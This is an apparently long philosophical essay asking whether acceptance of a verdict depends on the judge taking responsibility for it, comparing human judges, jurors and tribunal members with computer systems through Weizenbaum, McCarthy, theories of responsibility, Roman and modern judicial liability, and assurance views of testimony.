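# Why accepting a judgement may depend on the judge taking responsibility for it

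## The argument and where it came from

People often accept someone else's judgement on a question they could have kept disputing. Litigants go home after a verdict, and grant applicants stop arguing with the committee. One explanation for why they do this, and why they may be right to, is that a person has made the decision their own, must defend it if asked, and lives with the consequences. If this explanation is correct, a machine's verdict lacks something that greater accuracy would not supply. Computer scientists were already arguing about a related claim in the 1970s.

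Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit that is granted to anyone who cannot reasonably be expected to prepare a meal without help. She is turned down in a letter that reviews her medical history and says she does not meet the test because she can cook something simple if she rests in between. In one version of the case, a tribunal member reached the decision and signed it. In the other, a computer system produced both the decision and the letter, and nobody takes responsibility for the decision. No official has adopted it, and no one at the agency or the supplier will defend it as theirs. Suppose too that the result and the stated reasons are identical, word for word, that both routes go wrong equally often, and that she has the same right of appeal from each. What does she lack when the letter comes from the system?

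She might say that nobody would be embarrassed if it turned out that she cannot lift a pan. A sceptic will reply that she lacks nothing important, since the two letters are equally likely to be right. The case is artificial in one respect, because in most real benefit systems a department takes responsibility, at least nominally, for every letter it sends. The example removes that responsibility so that we can examine its absence.

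### Judgement, acceptance and the four premises

Judgement means a verdict on a question that rules or measurements do not settle by themselves. Adding up the claimant's accounts settles whether her savings exceed a limit, but deciding whether she can "reasonably" be expected to cook takes judgement, because the word leaves open how much pain and how many pauses a person has to put up with. Questions of guilt, merit, need and what ought to be done also take judgement. Two competent people can study the same file and reach different verdicts. People can therefore still dispute a verdict after it is given, which raises the question of what makes them stop.

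Acceptance means treating a judgement as settling the matter for oneself. It is easy to confuse with belief, but a person can believe a judgement is correct without accepting it. Suppose the claimant reads the letter from the system and thinks, on reflection, that she probably can manage a meal. She believes the verdict, but she may still regard the question as open, because she thinks the verdict just happens to match her own view, and she would change her mind tomorrow on her own evidence. A person can also comply with a judgement without accepting it. For example, a claimant who has to repay an advance might pay by the deadline because the agency would otherwise deduct the money, and on the same afternoon write to a newspaper to say that the decision is a disgrace.

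A person can also accept a judgement without believing it is right. A woman who thinks the tribunal member got it wrong may tell her family that the matter is decided and put the file away. New evidence might make her take it out again, but she has stopped arguing the old points. Her kind of acceptance most needs explaining, since a person who agrees with a verdict hardly needs another reason to stop disputing it.

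To take responsibility for a judgement is to make it one's own in advance: to stand behind it, to be ready to answer for it and to bear what follows. (Several kinds of responsibility are packed into that phrase.) An artifact is a made thing that issues verdicts, chiefly a computer system. The argument then has four premises:

1. Acceptance is more than belief.
2. The judge's taking responsibility for a judgement is a reason for accepting it.
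3. An artifact cannot take responsibility.
4. Nobody can supply the same reason on the artifact's behalf.

The conclusion is that an artifact's judgement cannot earn the same acceptance as a judgement for which somebody has taken responsibility.

The argument needs all of these premises. If acceptance were only belief, the claimant would need to ask only how likely each letter was to be right, and the signature would matter only as evidence of that. If responsibility gave her no reason to accept, she would lose nothing when it was absent. A premise about what machines cannot do still leaves room for a minister, a software company or the official who switched the system on to take responsibility for its decisions, so the argument must rule that out too. Even then, the conclusion is comparative. The claimant can still believe the system's verdict, obey it, or accept it on some other ground,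 such as being tired of pursuing the matter.

Scientific publishing offers a small practical example of the link between responsibility and acceptance. In a letter to *Physics Today*, Heinz Henisch and Rustum Roy (1977) described how the *Materials Research Bulletin* let authors choose a referee from a list of 23 associate editors, provided the referee accepted public responsibility for the standard of the paper. The title page named the referee after the words "Communicated by". Authors could still choose conventional anonymous refereeing, but more than half had used the named kind. Henisch and Roy attributed this to authors preferring somebody they know and trust to an anonymous reader who is probably a rival, so the figure does not prove that public responsibility attracted authors. Henisch and Roy did, however, consider the procedure sound only if the chosen referee took public responsibility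 for the judgement.

### Two readings

The claim that responsibility is a reason for acceptance can be descriptive or normative. The descriptive claim is that claimants more readily accept a decision when someone has taken responsibility for it. On the normative reading, a claimant would be right to give a signed refusal a standing that she denies an unsigned one.

Evidence for either reading does not prove the other. An experiment might find that claimants give up sooner when the letter is signed. If an invented name had the same effect, the result would show that signatures influence claimants without showing that a signature gives them a reason to accept the decision. Similarly, a sound argument that claimants ought to care who answers for a decision would still be sound if most of them never looked.

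### Weizenbaum and Arendt

The gap between the readings already appears in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976), the source of much of the later debate. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was a computer scientist at MIT. He wrote it in response to how people received ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that held typed conversations in English by following a script. The best-known script parodied a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions.

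In the book's introduction, which the magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested rigging the system so that he could examine people's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Some practising psychiatrists believed the program could develop into a nearly automatic form of therapy, and one group imagined a computer handling several hundred patients an hour.

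These are anecdotes about confiding in a program rather than accepting its verdict. They are still some evidence against the descriptive reading, because people were quick to treat the program as a person even though nobody was behind it. Weizenbaum nevertheless drew a normative conclusion. He wrote in the preface that one of the book's two main arguments is that there are tasks "which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can be made to do them.

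The subtitle contains the contrast Weizenbaum relied on. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computational activity that people can eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. When Weizenbaum died, The Tech's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), in MIT's student newspaper, described the book as a warning against giving machines "the responsibility for making genuinely human choices". In that phrase, responsibility means a job that somebody hands over, but the argument about acceptance needs it to mean that a judge who already has the job also answers for the result.

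Weizenbaum took the contrast from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In "Lying in Politics" (1971), her essay on the leaked Pentagon Papers, Arendt described officials who attached percentages to the risks and returns of the war in Vietnam and hoped to find laws that would make political events as predictable as physical ones. She wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated". In her view, human affairs are contingent, meaning they could always have gone otherwise, and no formula can change that.

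Arendt remarked that a reader of the memos might think somebody had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia, but she was criticising human officials. In the benefit case, a tribunal member can calculate too, by adding up the points on a form and signing whatever total comes out. Judging and calculating are different ways of reaching a verdict, and the difference does not correspond neatly to the one between people and machines. Nor does it settle who takes responsibility for the verdict afterwards, since a member who adds up the points and signs has taken responsibility for a calculation.

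### The dispute with McCarthy

John McCarthy, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in Physics Today (1977). He acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit on the problems computers might solve, except those that require understanding humans. McCarthy concluded, "His point is moral", but did not mean this as praise, because he thought the arguments were invective.

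Judges had come into the quarrel through McCarthy, who, according to Weizenbaum's book, asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the idea of a computer serving as a judge, a therapist or a teacher "a monstrous obscenity", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but objected that it would do so on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept. His objection comes very close to the argument about acceptance, except that it concerns the basis of the verdict rather than who takes responsibility for it.

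In April 1976, while the review was still a draft, the two men exchanged papers in which they debated the question in relation to psychotherapy, not the courtroom. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. But he argued that this intelligence must remain "alien" to a certain range of human affairs, because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through experience that necessarily differs from a human being's. He also feared that patients treated by computers would learn to regard themselves as mere objects.

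McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, responded to the point about experience two days later. He objected that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everybody else's. He asked for a definition of "obscenity" and asked how a graduate student in the field could be sure of not committing it. He also rejected the lesson Weizenbaum had drawn from Vietnam. He wrote that when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wants to criticise the assumptions, not rationality.

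In *Some Thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's Book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976), a more sympathetic reader at MIT, found important concerns beneath the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". He named the judge as a role that requires sharing a culture with the client, which is again the argument from alienness.

Ten years later the positions had hardly changed. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) placed no limit on people's eventual ability to put an understanding of humans into a program, though he called his expectation of success "just an opinion". He conceded that somebody might one day trust an expert system too much, but said this error would be "rudely corrected", like other errors of overconfidence.

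That reply treats misplaced trust as a mistake about quality, which bad results will expose. It does not help the claimant because, by assumption, the system in her case is right as often as the tribunal member. The argument from alienness does not quite fit her case either. It would no longer apply if a machine came to understand human affairs as well as any tribunal member, but there would still be nobody who takes responsibility for the decision in her letter.

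### The page attributed to IBM

A single typed page, supposedly from an internal IBM training in 1979, appeals to accountability where Weizenbaum had appealed to understanding. Its first line is "A computer can never be held accountable", and its second is that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that only someone whom others can hold to account may make such decisions. The page is also about who may decide, whereas the argument about acceptance is about what reason the people subject to a decision have to stop disputing it. And the page doesn't rule out a stand-in, so an agency could comply to the letter by having an official adopt each refusal that the system produces.

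Little is known about where the page came from. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison collected the available information in *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025). He reports that the image probably first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. The account that posted it gave the 1979 training as the source, and said in 2021 that a flood had destroyed the original two years earlier. Jonty Wareing, who also investigated, told Willison that somebody had found the page among their father's work documents. Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a staff member searched several times without finding it. The failed search is only weak evidence against the page's authenticity, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But the only source for the date and the link to IBM is the person who posted the image, so the page cannot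 be treated as evidence of what IBM's management thought in 1979.

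## What it means for a judge to own a decision

The word "accountable" on the page attributed to IBM covers several relations between a person and a decision. The tribunal member who refused the claimant may have meant every word of the letter, may have to explain it at a hearing, may face a reprimand for it, or may owe money because of it. Any one of these can be true without the others, and they often don't occur together, so we need to know which one is supposed to give the claimant a reason to stop arguing.

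### Four kinds of responsibility

Philosophers arrived at the main distinction while arguing about people with terrible childhoods. Some theories held that we are responsible for conduct that comes from our own values, which explains why we excuse people who act under hypnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Susan Wolf objected in 1990 that these theories ignore how people acquire their values. She thought that someone whose values result from a traumatic upbringing may be responsible only in a superficial sense.

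Gary Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that this sense is not superficial. Conduct that comes from a person's values shows where she stands on things that matter, and he called this attributability. But he agreed with Wolf that there is more to responsibility, because people also make demands on one another and react badly when others ignore those demands. He called this accountability. Neil Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* by saying that a person is accountable for an action if it is fair to sanction her for it. Suppose the tribunal member grew up in a family that treated every complaint of pain as malingering. Her refusal still expresses contempt for people in pain, but we might think it unfair to blame her as harshly as someone who had every chance to know better.

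David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory of responsibility also needs answerability. In his sense, people are answerable if they are open to assessment for the reasons they take to justify what they did. They are accountable if they are open to sanction, even one as mild as an expression of resentment, for flouting the demands that define a relationship.

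Shoemaker describes a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thinks her love reveals who she is, but that there is no point in asking her to justify it, so he counts it as attributability without answerability. To separate answerability from accountability, he imagines a husband, George, who misses his wife's hints every year and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed in him but does not try to punish him. In another version, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him.

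Angela Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, Smith (2012) suggested that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. Smith pointed out that we take back the word "coward" when we learn that obsessive-compulsive disorder kept someone from visiting a friend in hospital. The disorder explains his behaviour, but we don't hold him answerable for it. If George's wife one day lost patience and shouted at him about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so Smith sees no reason to say that he would then bear a different kind of responsibility.

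Part of this dispute matters little for judges. A mother's love may rest on no reasons, but a verdict is supposed to rest on them, so we can rightly ask anyone whose assessment it expresses to give them. Smith's point about George poses more of a problem, because it suggests that blame and the demand for reasons respond to the same fact. Even if she is right about morality, institutions give the jobs of blaming and asking for reasons to different people. She also allows that legal punishment may have further conditions.

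In the benefit case, each kind can turn up without the others if we change the people involved:

- **Attributability.** The member refused the claim because he has always believed that people exaggerate pain, but by the time she complains he has advanced dementia. The refusal still expresses his values. Nobody can usefully ask him for reasons or fairly discipline him, and he owes her nothing in law. (*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson's work, makes the general point that answerability depends on what a person is capable of when we call on him to answer, as well as when he acted.)
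- **Answerability.** The agency sends an official to the appeal hearing. She did not make the decision and privately disagrees with it, but the claimant may ask her for the reasons, and she has the authority to defend the refusal or concede. Smith might object that she is only explaining somebody else's reasons, so this is answerability by virtue of a job.
- **Accountability.** A manager took her post on the understanding that she would be the one to face a reprimand if her office wrongly refused a claim. She never saw this file, and the person who decided it left no notes, so she has no reasons to give.
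- **Liability.** An insurer pays the claimant compensation under a policy that the agency bought. It had no part in the decision and has done nothing wrong.

Writers on public administration often use "accountability" to cover several of these. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, include responsibility, answerability and openness to sanction. For them, answerability requires both that the official be able and willing to reveal the reasons and that somebody be entitled to ask for them. A member who would willingly explain the refusal to a colleague is therefore not answerable to the claimant unless the claimant is also entitled to ask.

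### Taking responsibility by choice

A person is responsible for a decision if she stands in the right relation to it, however others respond. Other people hold her responsible when they treat her as responsible, for example by blaming her. They can be wrong, as when an agency disciplines a member for a refusal that a colleague forged in her name. Taking responsibility is something she does herself.

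"Taking responsibility" can mean several things. *Moral Entanglement*, a paper about responsibility for what other people do, distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A member who admits that she misread a scan has accepted fault, and if she then promises to reopen the file, she has assumed an obligation. A politician who announces that he takes full responsibility and then carries on as before has at most accepted fault and assumed obligations, without fulfilling them.

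In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), the philosopher David Enoch argued that a person can, by an act of will, make herself responsible for something she would not otherwise be responsible for. Promising is a familiar power of this sort, since a person who promises to help creates an obligation to do so. Enoch was responding to Bernard Williams, who thought that people rightly feel a special regret about harm they caused without being at fault, and that this shows luck affects how we should judge people morally. Enoch thinks the regret is appropriate because people can have a duty to take responsibility for such harm, even though they were not responsible for it at first.

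The power has two limits. Enoch holds that we are responsible for our own actions, or perhaps our intentions, whether or not we acknowledge it. He also holds that he cannot become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, however sincerely he declares that he is, because it is too far from his own agency. Between these limits is what he calls the penumbra of agency, which includes the actions of one's country, the actions of one's young children and the unforeseen consequences of what one does. A footnote in *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (2023) contrasts this wide range with the views of Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz, who limit their discussions to things a person has done inadvertently.

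If Enoch is right, the tribunal member is responsible for the verdict because deciding the case was her own act. She can acknowledge that responsibility, but her signature does not create it. Her signature can add to her responsibility for the consequences. Suppose the claimant, having lost her benefit, tries to drain a pan of pasta and scalds herself in a way the member could not have foreseen. The member can take responsibility for that, and on Enoch's view she may have a duty to. Two members who reach the same verdict with equal care are therefore equally responsible for it, but one may have taken responsibility for much more of what follows. A passer-by's offer to take responsibility for the refusal would be like the Jefferson case.

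By taking responsibility for a decision, a judge acquires duties to explain, apologise and put things right. This is hardly mysterious, since a promise also changes what a person has to do next, and it leaves open who was to blame. The argument about acceptance can rely on this claim alone. It doesn't need the stronger claim that a judge can become responsible for a past event just by deciding to, which may seem odd because responsibility for an event looks like a fact about what has already happened.

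### The Roman judge who made the case his own

The judge in a classical Roman civil trial was a layman who heard a single case on brief instructions. According to *Remedy of prohibition against Roman judges in civil trials*, he was personally answerable if he did not follow them properly. Roman law described a judge who failed in certain ways as one who "makes the case his own" (*iudex qui litem suam facit*), and he could have to pay for the failure.

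*Book IV* of the *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century legal textbook, imposes a financial penalty on a judge who gives an unjust or partial decision, even out of ignorance. The surrounding rules make people pay for what others have done. A householder is liable if something thrown from his window injures a passer-by, and an innkeeper if his servants steal from a guest. But if a son who is still under his father's legal authority serves as a judge and decides unjustly, only the son can be sued.

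Historians disagree about which failures made a judge liable. Ernest Metzger (1998), in *Interrupting Proceedings in Iure*, notes that a judge who failed to give judgement could become liable to the plaintiff, so the rules had to distinguish a judge who stopped because the working day was over from one who stopped at the same hour without intending to return. A judge could also be liable for giving judgement when he should have adjourned. *De privati iudicis officio* argues from sources like these that classical judges were liable for breaches of procedure, such as missing the hearing or departing from the written instructions, whether or not they were at fault. On this account, the idea that the judge had to be culpable emerged only in the sixth century, and modern scholars inherited it from the jurist Theophilus. Some texts mention ignorance or deliberate evasion of the law, which makes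 this account harder to defend. Benedetto Monteleone (2025), in *Il iudex qui litem suam fecit nella Synopsis Basilicorum Maior*, still describes the liability as obscure.

The rule has recently attracted people looking for a precedent for making a human answer for an AI system's decisions. Variance Explained's *Heavy is the Head*, for example, describes it as covering improper, biased or corrupt verdicts. If the procedural reading is right, however, a judge who attended, followed his instructions and decided foolishly might have owed nothing, while a conscientious judge who overlooked a reason to adjourn might have had to pay. The rule would then be poor evidence that the Romans held judges liable for bad judgement. Even on the broader reading, a judge made the case his own only if he failed to do his job well.

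### Judges whom nobody can sue

Modern judges can rarely be sued for their decisions. In *Bradley v. Fisher* (1871), the United States Supreme Court held that judges of courts of general jurisdiction are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if the plaintiff alleges malice or corruption. The exceptions are narrow. A judge can be sued for a non-judicial act, such as firing an employee, or for acting where the court plainly had no jurisdiction. English law gives judges similar protection.

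*Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) shows how far judicial immunity can go. Harold Stump, an Indiana judge, approved a mother's petition to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who went into hospital believing that surgeons would remove her appendix. She learned that she had been sterilised only after she had married and failed to conceive. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge, because approving the petition was a judicial act and his court did not clearly lack jurisdiction.

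Courts justify judges' immunity from lawsuits mainly as a way to protect their independence. A judge who could lose her house over a ruling would have a motive to favour whichever party was more likely to sue. Without immunity, the loser in nearly any case could also fight the same dispute again by suing the judge and alleging malice. In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the Supreme Court added that a litigant can have a judge's errors corrected on appeal.

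The law deliberately shields judges from one of the most obvious personal consequences of a bad decision, in the expectation that they will decide better without it. This is a problem for any simple version of the claim that judges earn acceptance by bearing the consequences of their decisions. Some litigants may accept verdicts because they wrongly believe that judges suffer for their mistakes, but that would not give anyone a good reason to accept them.

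Judges still own their decisions in other ways. They usually sign them, and in important cases they publish reasons that lawyers can criticize for decades. Stump's name is in the title of a case that American law students still read. A judge can lose her post for serious misconduct, though seldom for an honest mistake, and she can be prosecuted for taking a bribe despite her immunity from damages. She may also worry about a decision, but the parties cannot know whether she does.

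When a decision is appealed, the appeal court examines it, and the party who won usually defends it. The judge who made it normally takes no part beyond the written reasons she has already given. She can sometimes correct or reopen her own decision, but this power is limited and often expires quickly. She has therefore done most of her answering for the decision by the time anyone complains about it.

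### What jurors take on

Jurors seem to own their decisions even less. Juries in English-speaking countries usually announce a criminal verdict without giving reasons, and the public often never learns who the jurors were. Courts also can't punish jurors for reaching the wrong verdict. English law settled this in *Bushell's Case* (1670), when a court freed a juror imprisoned for refusing to pay a fine for his part in acquitting two Quakers.

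Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that jurors take responsibility for their decisions. She starts from the fact that a juror may be about to inflict pain on an innocent person. Jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's place and think about what the crime and the verdict will do to everyone involved, so they can hardly avoid doubt. They then have to decide what kind of doubt they have, since it may mean that they need to talk for longer or that the evidence is too weak. Judges tell them little about what "reasonable doubt" means, and each jury has to work that out for itself. Chakravarti believes that a jury can take responsibility for its decision only by judging in this way, and not by calculating the best outcome.

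Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the reasonable-doubt standard to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge and punish because they believed this was God's task. Whitman suggested that the requirement of unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people share the responsibility. For Chakravarti, a jury's decision symbolises a willingness to be accountable for imposing a punishment.

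She makes a good case that the verdict belongs to the jurors, but a weaker one that they are accountable for it, because hardly anyone can call them to account afterwards. Most of what she describes also happens in private. A jury that tossed a coin could announce its verdict in the same words as one that had agonised for a week, and the defendant would not know the difference. Whitman's history is also mixed evidence, because a procedure that spreads the burden over twelve people leaves each with less of it.

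In American courts, the defence can ask for a poll after a guilty verdict, and each juror must then say in open court whether the verdict is theirs. A juror who says no can stop the court from accepting it. Jurors who say yes own the decision publicly, in front of the person they have convicted, though nobody may ask them for their reasons.

### Four abilities

These cases suggest four abilities to look for in any judge, human or artificial:

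1. **To author the judgement**, so that it expresses the judge's own assessment.
2. **To defend or withdraw it** when somebody challenges it.
3. **To repair** what it caused.
4. **To bear a cost** that matters to the one who bears it.

Owning a decision includes minding if it turns out to be wrong, which liability does not require. An insurer can pay a claim in full without anyone at the company minding. A judge may dread seeing her name on a reversal even if she never has to pay anything.

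| Ability | Immune judge | Juror |
|---|---|---|
| Author the judgement | Has it | Has it, jointly with the other jurors |
| Defend or withdraw it | Gives reasons once; has limited power to reopen | Gives no defence; can withdraw only until the court accepts the verdict |
| Repair what it caused | Mostly lacks it; owes no damages | Lacks it |
| Bear a cost that matters | Reputation, career and conscience | Mainly conscience |

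If taking responsibility requires all four in full, neither the judge nor the juror does it, so it cannot be what earns acceptance for ordinary court verdicts. A defender of the argument could reply that the legal system supplies what the individual lacks, since appeal courts correct mistakes and governments sometimes compensate wrongly convicted people. But then the convicted man's reason to accept the verdict depends partly on people who were not on the jury. Alternatively, taking responsibility could require only that a judge has made the decision and has to live with it. Jurors meet that standard if they take the task as seriously as Chakravarti hopes.

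## Why a judge's commitment can be a reason to believe the judgement

Even a judge whom nobody can sue may dread a reversal, which gives her a motive not to commit herself until she is fairly sure. On the incentive account, people who know about this motive can treat her verdict as a sign that she was fairly sure. Several philosophers have defended a different account, on which a person who gives her word gives others a reason to believe her that no sign could provide. Both accounts are about belief, so neither can explain on its own why anyone should accept a verdict she still thinks is wrong. But they might explain why the benefit claimant has more reason to believe the signed letter than the unsigned one.

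### What a judge's stake reveals

Suppose a judge can either decide a case or leave it to someone else. She gains 10 from giving a verdict, perhaps as a fee or as credit with her colleagues, and loses an amount L if somebody finds that the verdict was wrong. People find half of all errors. If p is her confidence in the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, then by giving it she can expect to gain

10 − ½ × (1 − p) × L

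She will decide the case only if her expected gain is not negative, so p must be at least 1 − 20/L. With L = 100, she gives a verdict only when she is at least 80% sure, and with L = 400 only when she is at least 95% sure. With L = 0, she gains 10 however unsure she is, so we can't infer her confidence from her verdict.

A judge's willingness to decide is also no evidence of her confidence when she has little to lose. A judge choosing between two verdicts can always be at least 50% sure of the more likely one, so an L of 40 or less never makes her hold back. The chance that an error is discovered matters as much as the size of the loss. If only one error in twenty were discovered, even a judge with 400 to lose would decide every case. So a signature on a decision that nobody will re-examine is weak evidence that the person who signed it was sure.

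The stake also shows only how confident the judge is. An arrogant judge who is 99% sure of everything will sign at almost any stake, and readers who don't know she is arrogant will believe her too readily.

### Published error rates and hard cases

Suppose now that the judge's confidence is well calibrated, so that she is right in 80% of the cases in which she is 80% sure, and so on. Suppose too that her cases are spread evenly between those in which she is 50% sure and those in which she is certain. Her stake then has these effects:

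| Loss if someone finds an error | Confidence she needs | Share of cases she decides | Share of those she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 100% | 75% |
| 100 | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 400 | 95% | 10% | 97.5% |

A reader who knows that the judge has 100 at stake can expect her verdicts to be right nine times out of ten. But a published error rate of 10% would justify the same expectation of a computer system, provided the tests were honest and the cases similar, even if nobody loses anything when the system is wrong. If the claimant knows that her two letters come from equally reliable sources, the tribunal member's stake gives her no further reason to believe the signed one.

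A defender of the incentive account might reply that an error rate is an average, whereas the member has put her name to this particular refusal. That is an advantage when the case is unusual, but a smaller one if the system also gives a confidence level for each verdict and someone has checked those levels against the results. The member's stake is most useful when nobody has counted the errors, or when readers have no reason to trust whoever counted them.

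The table also shows a drawback of high stakes. The judge with 400 to lose is nearly always right when she decides, but she leaves nine out of ten cases undecided, and these are the hard cases, where people most need a judge.

A tribunal member usually can't turn a case away, but she can protect herself in how she decides it. Suppose that half of all wrong refusals are discovered, because claimants appeal, but only one in twenty wrong awards is. If she cares only about avoiding discovered errors, she will refuse a claim only when she is more than about 91% sure that it fails. Her refusals would then be easy to believe, but her awards would be very weak evidence that the claims were sound. Raising L would not help, because it would raise the expected loss from both mistakes in the same proportion. Courts gave judges immunity from lawsuits partly to prevent a similar bias.

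### Giving one's word

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran argued that when a speaker tells somebody something, she openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her words a reason to believe it. He thinks we misdescribe what people do for each other in conversation if we treat their statements as signs. He distinguished believing a speaker from believing what she says. If a man with a strong Scottish accent tells you he is Scottish and the accent convinces you, you believe what he says, but you aren't taking his word for it.

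Moran's argument relies on a contrast between what people tell us and planted evidence. A footprint in a flower bed is evidence that somebody stood there, but we stop trusting it if we learn that someone put it there to make us think so. We know that speakers choose their words to affect what we believe, yet we still believe them. Moran concludes that we must be treating what they tell us as something other than ordinary evidence.

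*The Exchange of Words*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Moran's later book of the same name, rejects this argument, arguing that planted evidence misleads only if the person who planted it meant to mislead. For example, a walker who stamps deep prints in the snow so that her friends can follow leaves them excellent evidence of her route. The reviewer still agrees that people sometimes give each other the kind of assurance Moran describes.

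In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Edward Hinchman (2005) describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust you. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he acts as though she has given him no reason to think so, he slights her. He would not slight her if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else, or if he doubted only her watch, perhaps because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. Hinchman thinks the man slights her in the first case because she invited him to trust her and he refused. On his view, the man can gain a reason to believe her just by recognising that she means to give him one, although other things he knows may defeat it.

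Neri Marsili, who writes on assertion, complains that accounts of what it means to commit oneself to the truth of a statement are often vague. Robert Brandom gave a fairly definite account in *Making It Explicit* (1994), in a passage that Hinchman quotes. He says that a person who asserts something authorises others to repeat it and undertakes to show, if challenged, that she was entitled to say it. Hinchman agrees that she has this duty but thinks she owes it only to the person she told, who can complain that she misled him if she has no reason to offer.

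Benjamin McMyler pointed out that when a speaker takes responsibility for a claim, the hearer can refer challenges back to the speaker, which philosophers call passing the buck. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, gives the example of a man whose friend Frost has told him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If somebody asks the man to prove it, he doesn't have to search the shelves. He can say that Frost told him, and Frost then has to defend the claim. McMyler argued that this makes sense only if Frost has taken responsibility for the claim and his friend has recognised this. If Frost's words were just evidence, his friend would have had to assess them himself, and would have to defend his own conclusion.

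Comparing a judge with an instrument shows what is missing when nobody has given their word. Suppose the agency measures the claimant's grip with a gauge, which reads nine kilograms. The reading is evidence of her strength whether or not anybody intends it to be. She can ask when someone last calibrated the gauge, but she can't ask it to defend the number, and she doesn't slight it by ignoring the result. If she misreads the dial, the mistake is hers. She might complain to the manufacturer that the gauge is faulty, but the manufacturer made no claim about her grip.

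A verdict resembles an assurance in some ways. Not every statement is an assurance, since a student who answers an exam question doesn't expect the examiner to rely on the answer. Krista Lawlor, whose account Nickel discusses, says an assurance is meant to end inquiry, at least for the time being. A tribunal's letter is meant to do the same. But Lawlor also holds that whoever gives an assurance guarantees it against every reasonable alternative, and a tribunal member can seldom honestly give that guarantee on a question that takes judgement. She can promise to defend her verdict as reasonable, which is a weaker commitment than guaranteeing that it is true.

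The claimant also does the tribunal member no wrong by disbelieving her. The law gives the claimant a right of appeal, and nobody thinks she insults the tribunal by using it. On Hinchman's view, someone who declines to trust a friend about the time owes an explanation. A claimant who doubts an official's verdict on her life surely owes none, or at least much less of one.

### Lackey's eavesdropper

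Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view is that the assurance makes no difference to whether the hearer's belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates this with a case in which a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn listens unnoticed. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend has assured only you, but it's hard to see why that should make your belief better justified than hers.

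A similar objection is that a speaker's commitment is not in itself evidence of truth. A liar can offer to answer for what he says, and so can an honest person with poor judgement. Nickel reports Joseph Shieber's version, which requires testimony to lead people to believe things only if they are true. A guarantee doesn't meet this requirement, because in many ordinary situations people give one and are wrong.

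The obvious repair is to require that the speaker be reliable for her assurance to give a reason for belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Hinchman and Moran both accept such a condition in later work. Lackey objects that it is then unclear what the assurance contributes. *The epistemology of testimonal trust* presents the two objections as a dilemma. If the speaker need not be reliable, unreliable people could create reasons for belief simply by trusting one another. If she must be, trust seems to add nothing to her reliability.

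Moran responds to the eavesdropper case by agreeing that Evelyn has the same reason to believe your friend as you do, although only you have a right to complain if the shop turns out to be shut. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce the limit, but other drivers also have reason to expect that most people won't greatly exceed it. Similarly, anyone who knows that your friend has exposed himself to complaint can infer that he probably has good grounds for what he said.

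This deals with Evelyn, but if a right of complaint supports belief because speakers want to avoid complaints, the assurance view has become the incentive account, and a published error rate could support belief just as well. The reviewer admits that this is a reconstruction, since he does not recall Moran asking why a hearer should assume that the speaker has good grounds. Nickel describes a similar argument from other philosophers, who say that people take more care when they know that others may ask them for reasons. This is plausible, but it also makes the commitment a cause of reliability, which we could measure directly.

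Another reply is that an assurance can give the hearer a reason that the speaker's belief alone does not. Nickel imagines that Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are safe to eat. A device that reads the beliefs of Serena, whom he rightly trusts, shows that she believes they are. He may still not know whether to eat them, because he recently had food poisoning and wants stronger evidence than she would ask for. If Serena looks at him and tells him that they are fine, she may have taken his higher standard into account. Nickel draws the idea from Hinchman's later work, in which a speaker takes responsibility for meeting the hearer's standard as well as her own.

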